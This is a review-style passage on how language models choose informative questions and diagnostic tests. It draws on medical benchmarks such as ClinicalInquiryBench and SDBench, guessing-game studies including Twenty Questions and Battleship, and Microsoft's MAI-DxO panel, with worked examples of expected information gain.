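Suppose a patient has chest pain, and a model's two main hypotheses are a heart attack and a blood clot in the lungs. The model recommends a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors routinely order this test for chest pain, so it would match most reference lists and get a high rating for usefulness. But a large clot can also strain the heart and raise troponin, so a scan of the arteries in the lungs would separate the two hypotheses much better.

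A model can also get no credit for proposing a good test. If the patient's doctors went straight to a scan, a cheap and informative bedside check that the model proposed first wouldn't count, because it isn't in the case report.

A fixed list of good tests can't solve this, because the right test depends on which diagnoses a model lists. Together, the eleven models in the RareLens study listed an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per case. On average, two models' lists of five shared only one or two diagnoses. A test that separates the diagnoses on one model's list may have the same expected result for every diagnosis on another's.

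Rating tests one at a time also causes a problem when a model recommends several, because a judge could give full marks to five tests that all give the same information. For the web page, trying a second site or a third is useful on its own, but once the second has loaded, trying the third adds almost nothing.

Hindsight can also distort the scores. A case report gives the final diagnosis, and a test for that disease looks good in retrospect. At the time, a test for a more likely disease might have been the better choice, even though it would have come back negative. That choice would probably get no credit in a comparison with the published case.

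### When nobody asks for a test

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, comes closest to testing models that aren't told to ask questions. Doctors wrote separate grading criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations. The model replies to the last message as it would to a real user. In some conversations, the user has left out something important, and a good reply should ask for it.

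HealthBench therefore rewards a model for asking, unprompted, for information it needs. But its scores also count accuracy, completeness and clear advice, among other things, and a question earns points only if doctors thought a good reply would include it. The published scores don't show how often a reply that lists several possible explanations also includes a question that would separate them.

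In *Linking Knowledge to Care*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built ClinicalInquiryBench, a test of follow-up questions, from part of HealthBench. They kept 1,498 conversations that call for more context and gave each one a list of about five reference questions, weighted by importance. The model being tested has to write all its questions at once, and another model checks how many of the reference questions they cover.

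This makes the questions much easier to score, but the prompt now includes an instruction to ask. A model that never asks users questions without being told to could do very well on ClinicalInquiryBench and badly on the HealthBench conversations it came from.

The results for models without extra help were as follows:

| Model | Questions written | Weighted share of reference questions covered |
|---|---|---|
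| Claude Haiku, free to choose how many | 7 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet, free to choose how many | 10 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Haiku | 20 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20 | 64% |
| MedGemma-27B | 20 | 67% |

When Claude Sonnet asked twenty questions instead of ten, it covered only five percentage points more of the reference questions. Few patients would think that gain worth answering ten more questions. The benchmark counts it as an improvement because it measures only coverage, with no penalty for extra questions. Sun and colleagues chose not to penalise them because a question that the doctors didn't list may still be a good one. A model can therefore raise its score by asking about everything, even though the skill in asking discriminating questions lies largely in deciding which ones to leave out.

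They also had a model name best-case and worst-case diagnoses and then write questions to rule each one out, which is close to asking directly for discriminating questions. On FollowupBench, a similar benchmark, 26 such questions from Claude Haiku covered 72% of the reference questions. So did 26 questions based on related symptoms from a medical knowledge database. The questions written to rule out diagnoses may have been better at separating them, but coverage doesn't measure that.

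The reference questions have mixed purposes. In one of the paper's examples, a 35-year-old man complains of sharp stomach pains and wind, and the reference questions cover nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea and unintended weight loss. Nausea accompanies so many stomach complaints that asking about it may do little to separate them. Weight loss is probably more informative, because it would make some serious diseases more likely and a passing upset less likely.

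In another example, a parent asks how often to have a newborn vaccinated, and the reference questions include which country the family lives in. That question is useful because vaccination schedules differ between countries, but the model needs the answer only to choose a schedule, not to decide between competing explanations. A model could be good at asking for such context and still be poor at choosing questions that separate one illness from another.

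HealthBench seems to have no equivalent for technical troubleshooting that gives models incomplete fault reports and checks whether they ask a useful question without being told to.

### What developers tell their models about asking

Developers' published guidelines treat asking the user questions mainly as a way to clarify a request. In the first version of its Model Spec (May 2024), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to ask rather than guess when a query was noticeably unclear and a user was there to answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) similarly says that Claude should ask for clarification when there is genuine ambiguity.

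When a user writes "My page won't load," what they want is clear and only the cause is unknown, so the message isn't ambiguous in this sense. A model could follow both of these instructions and still only list possible causes, though more general instructions to be helpful might lead it to suggest a check.

Anthropic has also published its chatbot's standing instructions. In the 2025 versions, it told Claude to try to address an ambiguous query before asking for more information, and to avoid overwhelming people with more than one question per reply. A list of twenty questions that scores well on ClinicalInquiryBench would break the one-question limit. The limit also makes the choice of question more important.

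These guidelines describe what the companies want. They aren't evidence of what the models do, and a model may ask more or less often than its developer intended.

### A rubric that requires the link

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer a more suitable way to mark such replies. Their rubric gives marks from 1 to 5 for several aspects of a model's reply, including its choice of tests. It is for medical cases, but the marks for tests are easy to illustrate with the failed web page:

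| Mark | What the rubric requires | A reply that might get this mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tests that are vaguely appropriate but poorly targeted | "Check your connection and your browser settings." |
| 4 | Well-targeted tests with a reason for each | "See if the laptop reaches the router, in case the Wi-Fi is down. Switch off your extensions, in case one is blocking the page." |
| 5 | The best tests in order of priority, with explicit links to the hypotheses and some thought for cost and likely yield | "First try another site, which takes ten seconds. If it loads, suspect the site or an extension. If it doesn't, suspect the Wi-Fi or DNS." |

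The reply in the last row explains what each result would mean for the whole list. The wording for a 5 doesn't strictly require this, since a reply could link each test to just one hypothesis. The rubric's section on seeking information is clearer. Its top mark requires "discriminating requests", an explanation of how the information would affect the interpretation or the action, and no unnecessary questions. A reply that misses an essential question can score at most 2 in that section.

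The rubric also rates a reply as poor if it asks nothing when the task allows questions and important information is missing. The section on uncertainty gives a 2 for stock advice such as "please consult a doctor". A reply gets a 3 if it names the source of the uncertainty, for instance by saying that ruling out a condition requires a chest X-ray. To get a 5, it should also propose a proportionate next step where the task calls for one, or explain why nobody can settle the matter yet.

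Several of the rubric's rules would avoid the problems with reference lists. Markers judge a reply by what the model could have known at the time, accept equivalent tests, and give credit for a justified decision not to test. Jiang and colleagues also warn that marks may not be comparable between tasks that let the model ask questions and tasks that only ask it for a plan. A similar caution applies to comparing models that were told to propose tests with models that weren't.

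This is only a proposal so far, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different markers would agree or whether the marks measure what they should. A rubric that rewards explicit links could also reward phrases that merely claim a link. A model can write "this will help distinguish A from B" after any test, and a marker would have to work out what A and B each predict to know whether the claim was true.

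That check is feasible for a short list. Researchers could give models incomplete problems that don't mention tests or questions, and keep the replies that list at least two explanations. Experts would then estimate how likely each result of the proposed step is under each explanation the model listed, as in Heuer's table, and calculate the step's EIG.

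## How informative are models' questions in guessing games?

In a guessing game, researchers can calculate a question's EIG without asking experts to estimate any probabilities, because they know every possible answer, can make all of them equally likely, and can check the reply to a question for each one. If the hidden animal is one of sixteen equally likely animals, six of which can fly, "Can it fly?" has an EIG of 0.95 bits.

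Games are also easy to run, because a simulated answerer can be given the hidden item and reply to as many questions as the researchers like. In Twenty Questions, the best-known example, twenty yes/no answers are enough to identify one item among about a million if each question splits the remaining items in half.

### Early studies of Twenty Questions

To ask good questions, a player has to know which candidates have which properties. *Is It Smaller Than a Tennis Ball?* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) tested this knowledge by having models answer the yes/no questions instead of asking them. Only the largest model had enough of this knowledge to play well, and even it had trouble with the shapes and sizes of objects. A model that can't tell which objects are smaller than a tennis ball can't predict how a question about size would divide them.

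Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, then had GPT-3.5-turbo ask the questions. They gave it a list of 8 or 16 candidates and told it to find the hidden one in as few questions as possible. It could always ask a question that split the candidates evenly. For example, a list of eight might contain four fruits and four weapons, with two of the fruits being sweet.

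Psychologists have used the same game since the 1960s to study how children's questions develop. Young children tend to name candidates one by one ("Is it a dog?"), while older ones ask about properties that several candidates share. With eight candidates, naming one has an EIG of 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for asking about a property that four of them share.

GPT-3.5's first question was almost as informative as the best possible one, but its later questions had a lower expected information gain than those of a simple program that named one candidate at a time. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3.5, since a player who narrows the list quickly has less left to learn. But GPT-3.5 also asked questions after earlier replies had identified the item. It came closer to the best strategy when Bertolazzi and colleagues told it to list the remaining candidates before each question.

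### Hiding the list of candidates

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, tested how much models depend on having the candidates in view. In their game, Guess My City, the hidden city is one of the 40 most populous in the world. The initial entropy is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. Five yes/no questions can separate at most 32 cities, so a player needs at least six to be sure of separating all 40, and then has to name the right one. A player who always split the list as evenly as possible would finish in 5.8 turns on average, including the turn in which they named the city. (The average is below six because the player sometimes names the right city early.)

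Each model played 120 games in each condition, three for every city, with a limit of 30 turns. In one condition, it saw an updated list of the remaining cities, arranged by region and country, before each question. In the other, it saw only the earlier questions and replies. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave the replies and crossed off the cities they ruled out. Pedrozo and colleagues measured realised information gain, the fall in entropy after each reply.

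| Model | Games won, list shown | Bits per turn, list shown | Games won, list hidden | Bits per turn, list hidden | Total bits, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Paprika training | 100% | 0.63 | 78% | 0.40 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 | 5.32 |
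| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 | 5.11 |

When the list was visible, most of the models won every game. Qwen3-30B with reasoning took 7.1 turns on average, close to the 5.8 needed with perfect play. With the list hidden, it took 14.9.

The largest difference was between Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning. With the list hidden, it won 94% of its games when it could reason before asking and 8% when it couldn't. Even without reasoning, it gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits (last column), enough to leave only one or two cities on the researchers' list in a typical game, but it usually failed to name the city within 30 turns. Its gain per turn was low partly because nearly every game ran to that limit.

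When the list was hidden, the model also couldn't know that there were only 40 candidates, because its instructions mentioned a secret city but not the number of possible cities. "Does the city have more than a million people?" is a sensible question for someone considering every city in the world, but it would score zero because it rules out none of the 40 largest. The scores with the list hidden therefore understate how reasonable some questions were.

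Reasoning wasn't essential for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of its games without it. Its effect is also harder to isolate in Qwen3-30B than in Qwen3-8B. Pedrozo and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B, but for Qwen3-30B they compared two separately released versions, which may differ in other ways.

Paprika is a training method that uses language games to make models better at seeking information. With the list hidden, the Paprika-trained version of Llama gained slightly more information per turn than the ordinary version and finished in 17.2 turns instead of 18.7, but it won slightly fewer games. Results varied too much between games for these small differences to show that the training helped.

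### Questions considered but not asked

Pedrozo and colleagues also examined questions that appeared in the two reasoning models' written reasoning but were not asked. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out every question mentioned in the reasoning, then calculated how much information each would have gained if asked. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered 9.7 questions per turn and asked the best of them 19% of the time. The figures for Qwen3-30B were 7.6 and 25%.

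These low rates come from scoring that depended on information the models didn't have. With the list shown, the best question that Qwen3-30B considered would have gained 1.40 bits on average. No yes/no question can have an EIG above 1 bit, so the gains must have been calculated from the true reply. If the hidden city is Tokyo, for example, asking "Is it Tokyo?" at the start gains all 5.32 bits, even though the question's EIG is only 0.17 bits and a good player would normally reject it.

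So a model could make the best choice available at every turn and still get a low score. The analysis does show that the models had several candidate questions, and that they picked the one that turned out to have the highest gain more often than a random choice among 8 or 10 would. Judging whether they chose well would require comparing the questions' expected information gains (EIGs).

### Questions that allow any answer

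People who describe a fault or an illness can say more than "yes" or "no". In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) let a model ask almost anything to identify an everyday object, such as an abacus. It couldn't ask what the object was, and it received no list of candidates. Each setting had 858 games, one for each object, and the model failed a game if it hadn't identified the object within 50 turns.

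Questions are harder to score when the reply could be any sentence. Hutson and colleagues tried two measures, both based on the actual reply.

The first tracks beliefs about properties such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". After each reply, a language model lists the relevant properties and scores each from −1 to 1 according to how strongly the reply supports it. It turns a score against a property into support for its opposite, so evidence against "plastic" counts as evidence for "not plastic". A program multiplies each property's current weight by *e* raised to its score and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The information gain is the distance between the old beliefs b and the new beliefs b′, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

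IG = Σ b′ log(b′ / b)

Suppose "metal" and "wooden" each have a weight of 0.5, and the reply supports "metal" with a score of 0.9 and doesn't mention wood. The weight for "metal" rises to 0.71, the weight for "wooden" falls to 0.29, and the gain is about 0.13 bits. The gain measures how far the beliefs moved, which isn't always how much the uncertainty fell. Under the published formula, a property that comes up for the first time also adds a lot to the gain, because its earlier weight counts as almost zero. The measure may therefore reward questions on new subjects as well as questions that narrow down the possibilities.

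The second measure uses ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, such as "knives are sharp". A program finds the properties closest in meaning to the reply and keeps only the objects with at least one of them. The gain is the fall in entropy, assuming all the remaining objects are equally likely, so cutting 400 objects to 100 gains 2 bits. This measure is simpler, but it can remove the right object if the database lacks a fact about that object.

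Both measures predicted game length. An increase of one standard deviation in the first measure was associated with a 43% shorter game, and the same increase in the second with a 19% shorter game. The first measure also predicted game length for people, more closely than for models, but there were only four human players, and two of them were among the paper's authors.

This link doesn't prove that better questions shortened the games. Early questions can usually reveal more, and a short game has only early questions, so its average information gain would tend to be higher anyway.

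Restricting which questions a model can ask gives more direct evidence that the questions matter. Llama-3.3-70B found the object in 39.4% of games when it could ask anything and 32.1% when it could ask only yes/no questions. The difference was small because only 5.9% of its questions in the unrestricted games were open-ended. When Hutson and colleagues required open-ended questions for everything except final guesses, Llama found the object in 97.4% of games. The same rule raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.1% to 98.5%.

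An open question can provide more than one bit of information, so "What is it made of?" provides more than "Is it metal?" The improvement therefore doesn't mean that Llama became better at splitting the candidates. But Llama could have asked open questions from the start and mostly didn't.

Llama often asked a string of near-identical questions, such as whether the object came from Ohio, then New York, then Germany. The average gain fell sharply over such runs. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row, such as two about location, greatly raised its success rate, to 80.0%, even though the model could still ask yes/no questions.

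### Running questions as programs

Grand and colleagues used a version of Battleship in which EIG can be calculated even though there are far too many possible answers to list. One player, the Captain, has up to 15 questions and 40 shots to sink the ships on an 8×8 board, and a partner, the Spotter, answers the questions. They recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards, and had models play on the same boards.

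To be scored, a question is first turned into a short Python program. For "Is there a ship in the top row?", the program takes a board and checks that row for a ship. The program is then run on many generated boards that fit the hits and misses so far. If boards with 30% of the total probability give a "yes", and one reply in ten is wrong, the question's expected information gain (EIG) is 0.46 bits, compared with a maximum of 0.53 at that error rate.

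The computer then multiplies the weight of each board that fits the reply by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, and rescales all the weights. One wrong reply therefore makes the true board less likely without ruling it out.

The human players' questions had an average expected information gain (EIG) of 0.35 bits. Llama-4-Scout, a small model without reasoning, asked questions with zero EIG 18.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. People and GPT-5 rarely did. Each question's program gives a definite reply for any board, so a question has zero EIG only if it is redundant, meaning that every board still possible gives the same reply.

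Choosing among several candidate questions almost eliminated redundant ones. The model proposed up to ten questions, the computer calculated the expected information gain (EIG) of each, and the Captain asked the one with the highest EIG. Redundant questions fell to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. Average EIG rose by as much as 0.227 bits and reached up to 94.2% of the maximum, well above the human average. Even GPT-5's questions became more informative. These gains show that the models could already produce better questions than the ones they asked without this selection step.

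Grand and colleagues also tested 15 models as the Spotter, using questions from the human games. GPT-4o-mini was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, while o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 matched or beat the human players. Many models had particular trouble with questions that depended on earlier turns. GPT-4o correctly answered 72.8% of questions about the board alone, but 60.4% of those that needed more context, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", where "it" is a ship mentioned earlier.

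Answering accurately also matters for asking questions, because a model that can't work out the reply when it can see the ships is unlikely to predict the reply for hypothetical boards. Models did much better when they wrote a program to find the answer. Combining this with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average.

### Why better questions barely improved the shooting

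Choosing questions by EIG hardly improved the two weaker models' shooting. Grand and colleagues measured shooting with a different F1 score, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. Llama-4-Scout started at 0.367 and GPT-4o at 0.450, and better questions raised those scores by only 0.021 to 0.026.

The models still had to turn the replies into shots by themselves. A Captain that learns there is a ship in the top row has to combine this with the earlier replies, the hits and misses, and the ways the ships could fit to decide which square to hit. Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't do this well. A question chosen for what it reveals about the whole board may also be of little help in choosing the best next shot.

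They therefore added a rule for choosing shots. For each square, the computer adds up the weights of all the boards with a ship there, and the Captain fires at the square with the highest total. Another rule, described earlier, looks one step ahead to decide whether to ask or shoot. The weaker models tended to use up their questions early without this rule, which spread the questions out so that the Captain could ask some after seeing where the first shots landed.

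With all three rules, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.764 and GPT-4o's to 0.782, both above the 0.716 that GPT-5 scored without help. Grand and colleagues also compared games on the same board, counting a win for whichever player sank the ships in fewer shots. Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

Llama-4-Scout deserves only part of the credit for this, because in the full system it only suggests questions. A separate program chooses among them, decides when to ask and picks every shot. This works because the program can generate possible boards, which is easy for Battleship but much harder for faults in a computer or diseases in a patient. The rules for choosing questions and shots did not significantly improve GPT-5's play. Grand and colleagues think GPT-5 may already do something similar internally. They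 didn't test it with all three rules because of the cost.

The number of questions a player asks is also a poor guide to skill. Human pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, but people and GPT-5 asked about eight per game on average, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15 and shot less accurately.

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who? to see whether the results held outside Battleship. In this game, players identify a hidden character by asking about features such as age, clothing and facial hair. The rules for choosing questions and moves raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.7% to 90.0% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30.0% to 72.4%.

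### Results from more recent models

Newer models also differ in how well they use the replies. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash on Twenty Questions. Models that asked more informative questions generally identified the item more often, but some with similar average EIGs had very different success rates. When Huang and colleagues then gave several models the same finished dialogues and asked each to name the item, stronger models were right more often.

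They also found that models' early questions removed most of the candidates, but later ones often failed to separate the few similar items that remained. This may be partly because, as the game went on, more of the remaining probability was on items for which neither "yes" nor "no" was clearly right. Stronger models could still learn something from an unclear reply. Real diagnosis also requires separating close candidates at the end, so a high average EIG over a whole game can hide a weakness at the stage where the choice of question matters most.

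In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) tested six models released that year. A model reads between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has to identify a secretly chosen one. It can ask only as many yes/no questions as it would need if each one halved the remaining candidates, which is four for 16 paragraphs and ten for 1,024. A second copy of the same model, which sees only the chosen paragraph, answers the questions. Each model played 68 games.

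Potash estimated how informative the opening questions were from how often the reply was "yes". If half the replies are "yes", the estimate is a full bit.

| Model | "Yes" replies to the opening question | Estimated bits | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.93 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 | 72% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 | 66% |
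| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 | 41% |

The estimated bits and the win rate correlate at 0.88, but with only six models the result depends heavily on Claude Opus 5. Chance could explain most of the differences among the other five.

The estimates can also be higher or lower than the questions' actual EIGs. Suppose half of a model's questions apply to a quarter of the paragraphs and the other half apply to three quarters. Half the replies will be "yes", giving an estimate of one bit, although each question has an EIG of only 0.81 bits. Wrong replies can make the estimate too low. Three other models judged the replies in Potash's games, and all three agreed that 34 of Claude Opus 5's replies were wrong. In 32 of those, it had said "no" when the answer was "yes". Wrong replies accounted for 82% of the failures that Potash analysed for this model, so its low share of "yes" replies is weaker evidence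 about its questions than it seems.

In 63% of the other five models' failures, the replies were right but fitted more than one paragraph, and the model chose the wrong one. In all six models, the final guess very rarely contradicted the replies. At least in this game, the models could use what they had learned, and they lost mainly because replies were wrong or because they hadn't learned enough.

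The limit on questions is strict enough that even good ones can fail. In one game with 16 paragraphs, Claude Opus 5 cut the candidates to 9, then 5, 3 and 2, with every reply correct, and then guessed wrong. Potash attributes the loss to a lack of information, but the four questions had a combined EIG of 3.87 bits out of a possible 4, assuming the paragraphs were equally likely. Two candidates remained because the target fell in the larger group each time.

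GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 found a way to split large sets almost exactly in half. In games with at least 64 paragraphs, more than a fifth of their questions were about titles or names, such as whether the name began with a letter from A to G. Nothing in the instructions suggested this. The strategy is excellent for the game, but it wouldn't work in a clinic, because patients don't know the name of an illness that hasn't been diagnosed.

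### What games leave out

A guessing game usually guarantees that the right answer is among the candidates, even if the player can't see them. Such a game therefore can't test whether a model would notice that the true cause was missing from its list.

The instructions also tell the model to ask questions, and often how to choose them. Those for Guess My City tell it to aim to eliminate about half the remaining possibilities, and Potash's recommend an even split. High scores show that a model can follow this advice, but they don't show that it would ask a good question unprompted.

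Most of these games make every candidate equally likely at the start, which affects which questions are most informative. Suppose instead that one of eight possible illnesses has a probability of 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each. A question that separates them into two groups of four has an EIG of 0.72 bits, while a question that applies only to the most likely illness has an EIG of 0.93 bits. Testing one candidate at a time, a beginner's mistake in Twenty Questions, would be the better choice here.

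Questions with no EIG may also serve a purpose between people. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (2023) reports that human players, too, ask uninformative questions at certain points in a game, and suggests that these questions help them succeed in complex scenes. A player might, for instance, want to confirm that both people mean the same object. A score based only on EIG gives such questions no credit.

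These studies also mostly leave out how burdensome each question is to ask. Battleship limits the number of questions, but each one counts equally toward the limit. Huang and colleagues also treat all questions as equally burdensome, and name this as a limitation because real questions differ in effort, delay, invasiveness and risk.

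## Can models find the questions and tests that settle a diagnosis?

Researchers can set up a diagnosis like a guessing game, in which the model must request information from a simulated answerer that has the patient's records.

For years, models mostly did the easier task of reading a complete written case and naming the illness, often by choosing from a few options. A doctor had already asked the useful questions, ordered the useful tests and left out much of what didn't matter, so a model could score very well without ever choosing a next step.

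### From written cases to consultations

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned exam questions of this kind into consultations. The model started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could question a simulated patient before choosing its answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 never asked anything unless the prompt gave them the option. When they were given the option, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the same initial facts.

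Li and colleagues found that a key difficulty was deciding when to ask and when to answer. Accuracy improved by 22.3% when the model first assessed its confidence repeatedly and gave written reasons, but it was still 10.3% lower than when the model had all the information at the start.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, introduced a similar test called CRAFT-MD. An early version supplied 140 of MediQ's cases, all about skin disease. According to Harvard Medical School, all four models in the study did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports the same drop for questions from neurosurgeons' board exams.

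In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) let the model ask questions and order examinations and scans, up to a total of 20 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly diagnosed 62.1% of the exam-based cases and GPT-4 51.6%. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 25% with only ten requests, and was slightly lower with 30 than with 20. A model's score on the original exam questions only weakly predicted its score in the consultations.

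These models are all old now. The three benchmarks also scored models mainly on their final diagnosis, so the only penalty for a wasted request was a lost turn.

### A price for every test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), counts spending as part of the result. Its Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The model, or a doctor taking the benchmark, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

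A second model, o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper. It has the whole case, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request, such as one for a chest CT scan with contrast. It politely refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results or offer hints.

Many requests were for information that the published case didn't include. At first, the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available. But this revealed which requests the patient's own doctors hadn't made, and so discouraged other reasonable approaches. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without saying that it was invented. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

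A third model, o3, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

A program prices each test from the 2023 price list of a large US health system. A visit to the doctor costs $300 and covers all the questions the model asks before it next orders a test, so redundant questions usually add nothing to the bill, unlike redundant scans.

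### How the models spent, and how a panel spent less

Nori and colleagues first gave the models only brief instructions. Those that ordered few tests were right in 30–50% of cases. The most accurate were right in 70–79%, but spent between $4,000 and $7,900 per case. Nori and colleagues think the weaker models considered too few diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the diagnoses they had not considered.

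The most accurate model, o3, also had the highest diagnostic costs. The researchers read a selection of its cases and concluded that it ordered tests that seemed reasonable for its current differential, rather than those that would most reduce its uncertainty per dollar.

Their alternative is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a differential of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
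- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best discriminate between the leading hypotheses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

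The panel debates and then asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. Dr. Test-Chooser's job is to pick the tests that best discriminate between the hypotheses, but the system relies on the language model's judgment for this and doesn't calculate any test's expected information gain (EIG).

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 proposed a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons that the patient could have found in the hospital, which made hand sanitiser an obvious and inexpensive thing to ask about. When the panel asked, the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total of $795.

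| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel was only 3.3 points more accurate than o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But it spent 40% less, and with a budget it spent 69% less. So o3 alone spent a lot on tests it didn't need to reach a diagnosis. It is harder to say how many of those tests were uninformative, because the panel also saved money by getting the same information more cheaply.

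Nori and colleagues found that the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models they tried, with the largest gains for weaker models. The versions they compared differ in their budgets and in what the panel may request, but all have the same panel members. The improvement might therefore come from choosing tests that separate the hypotheses, from having a devil's advocate or simply from deliberating for longer.

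A smaller experiment on the 56 newest cases limited the panel, which normally makes several requests at once, to one request at a time. Its accuracy stayed at 83.9%, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. Seeing each result before choosing the next test evidently made some tests unnecessary. In a real clinic, testing this way might require the patient to come back more often.

### One case, from the first complaint to the deciding test

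Nori and colleagues published a full transcript of the panel working on a case from June 2025. They ran the panel on the day the journal published the case, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

The opening summary described a 63-year-old woman with shortness of breath and swelling. Scans had shown thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen. The panel began by asking 15 questions in three rounds. Many were broad, and several, such as those about chemical exposures and jaundice, found nothing. But the panel learned that she had been very thirsty for two months and that doctors had diagnosed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that makes the body lose too much water. It also learned that the thickened tissue surrounded both kidneys and the aorta.

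The panel then listed three hypotheses. The leading one was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in many organs. The others were Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare condition in which cells called histiocytes build up in tissues, and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

The panel's first choice was a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The test is cheap, and a very high level would have strongly favoured the first hypothesis, IgG4-related disease, over the other two. The level was normal, so the panel moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third. It sensibly kept the disease on the list, because some patients with it have normal levels. In the same round, the panel ordered tests for two general markers of inflammation. Both were high, which helped less because all three diseases can cause inflammation.

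Erdheim–Chester disease now ranked first, and the panel ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidneys. This was the deciding test because each of the three diseases should look different under the microscope. The panel also ordered X-rays of both legs, noting that Erdheim–Chester disease often hardens the leg bones symmetrically, which lymphoma seldom does. It asked the laboratory to check the biopsy for a mutation in the BRAF gene, partly because the result would help choose a treatment.

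The biopsy showed the expected histiocytes, the X-rays showed the symmetrical pattern, and the mutation was present. The panel correctly diagnosed Erdheim–Chester disease.

The panel considered what rival hypotheses predicted, as Heuer asks analysts to do, at least for the IgG4 test, the biopsy and the X-rays. However, the transcript marks the findings that the gatekeeper invented, including the IgG4 level, the appearance of the biopsy, the X-rays and the diagnosis of diabetes insipidus, a well-known feature of Erdheim–Chester disease. The thirst and the mutation came from the published case. The gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis and produced textbook results to match it. The transcript is therefore good evidence that the panel chose sensible tests, but not that the tests would have given such clear results in a real patient.

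### The comparison with doctors

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* compares the panel's best accuracy, 85.5%, with an average of 20% for 21 practising doctors from the US and UK. The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and used the same gatekeeper. They averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. The best doctor was right in 41% of cases, and even GPT-4o was more accurate than that doctor and spent less.

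All 21 doctors were generalists, and 17 worked in primary care. The journal chooses hard, instructive cases, often ones that a family doctor would refer to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a model that covers every specialty should instead be compared with a whole hospital team.

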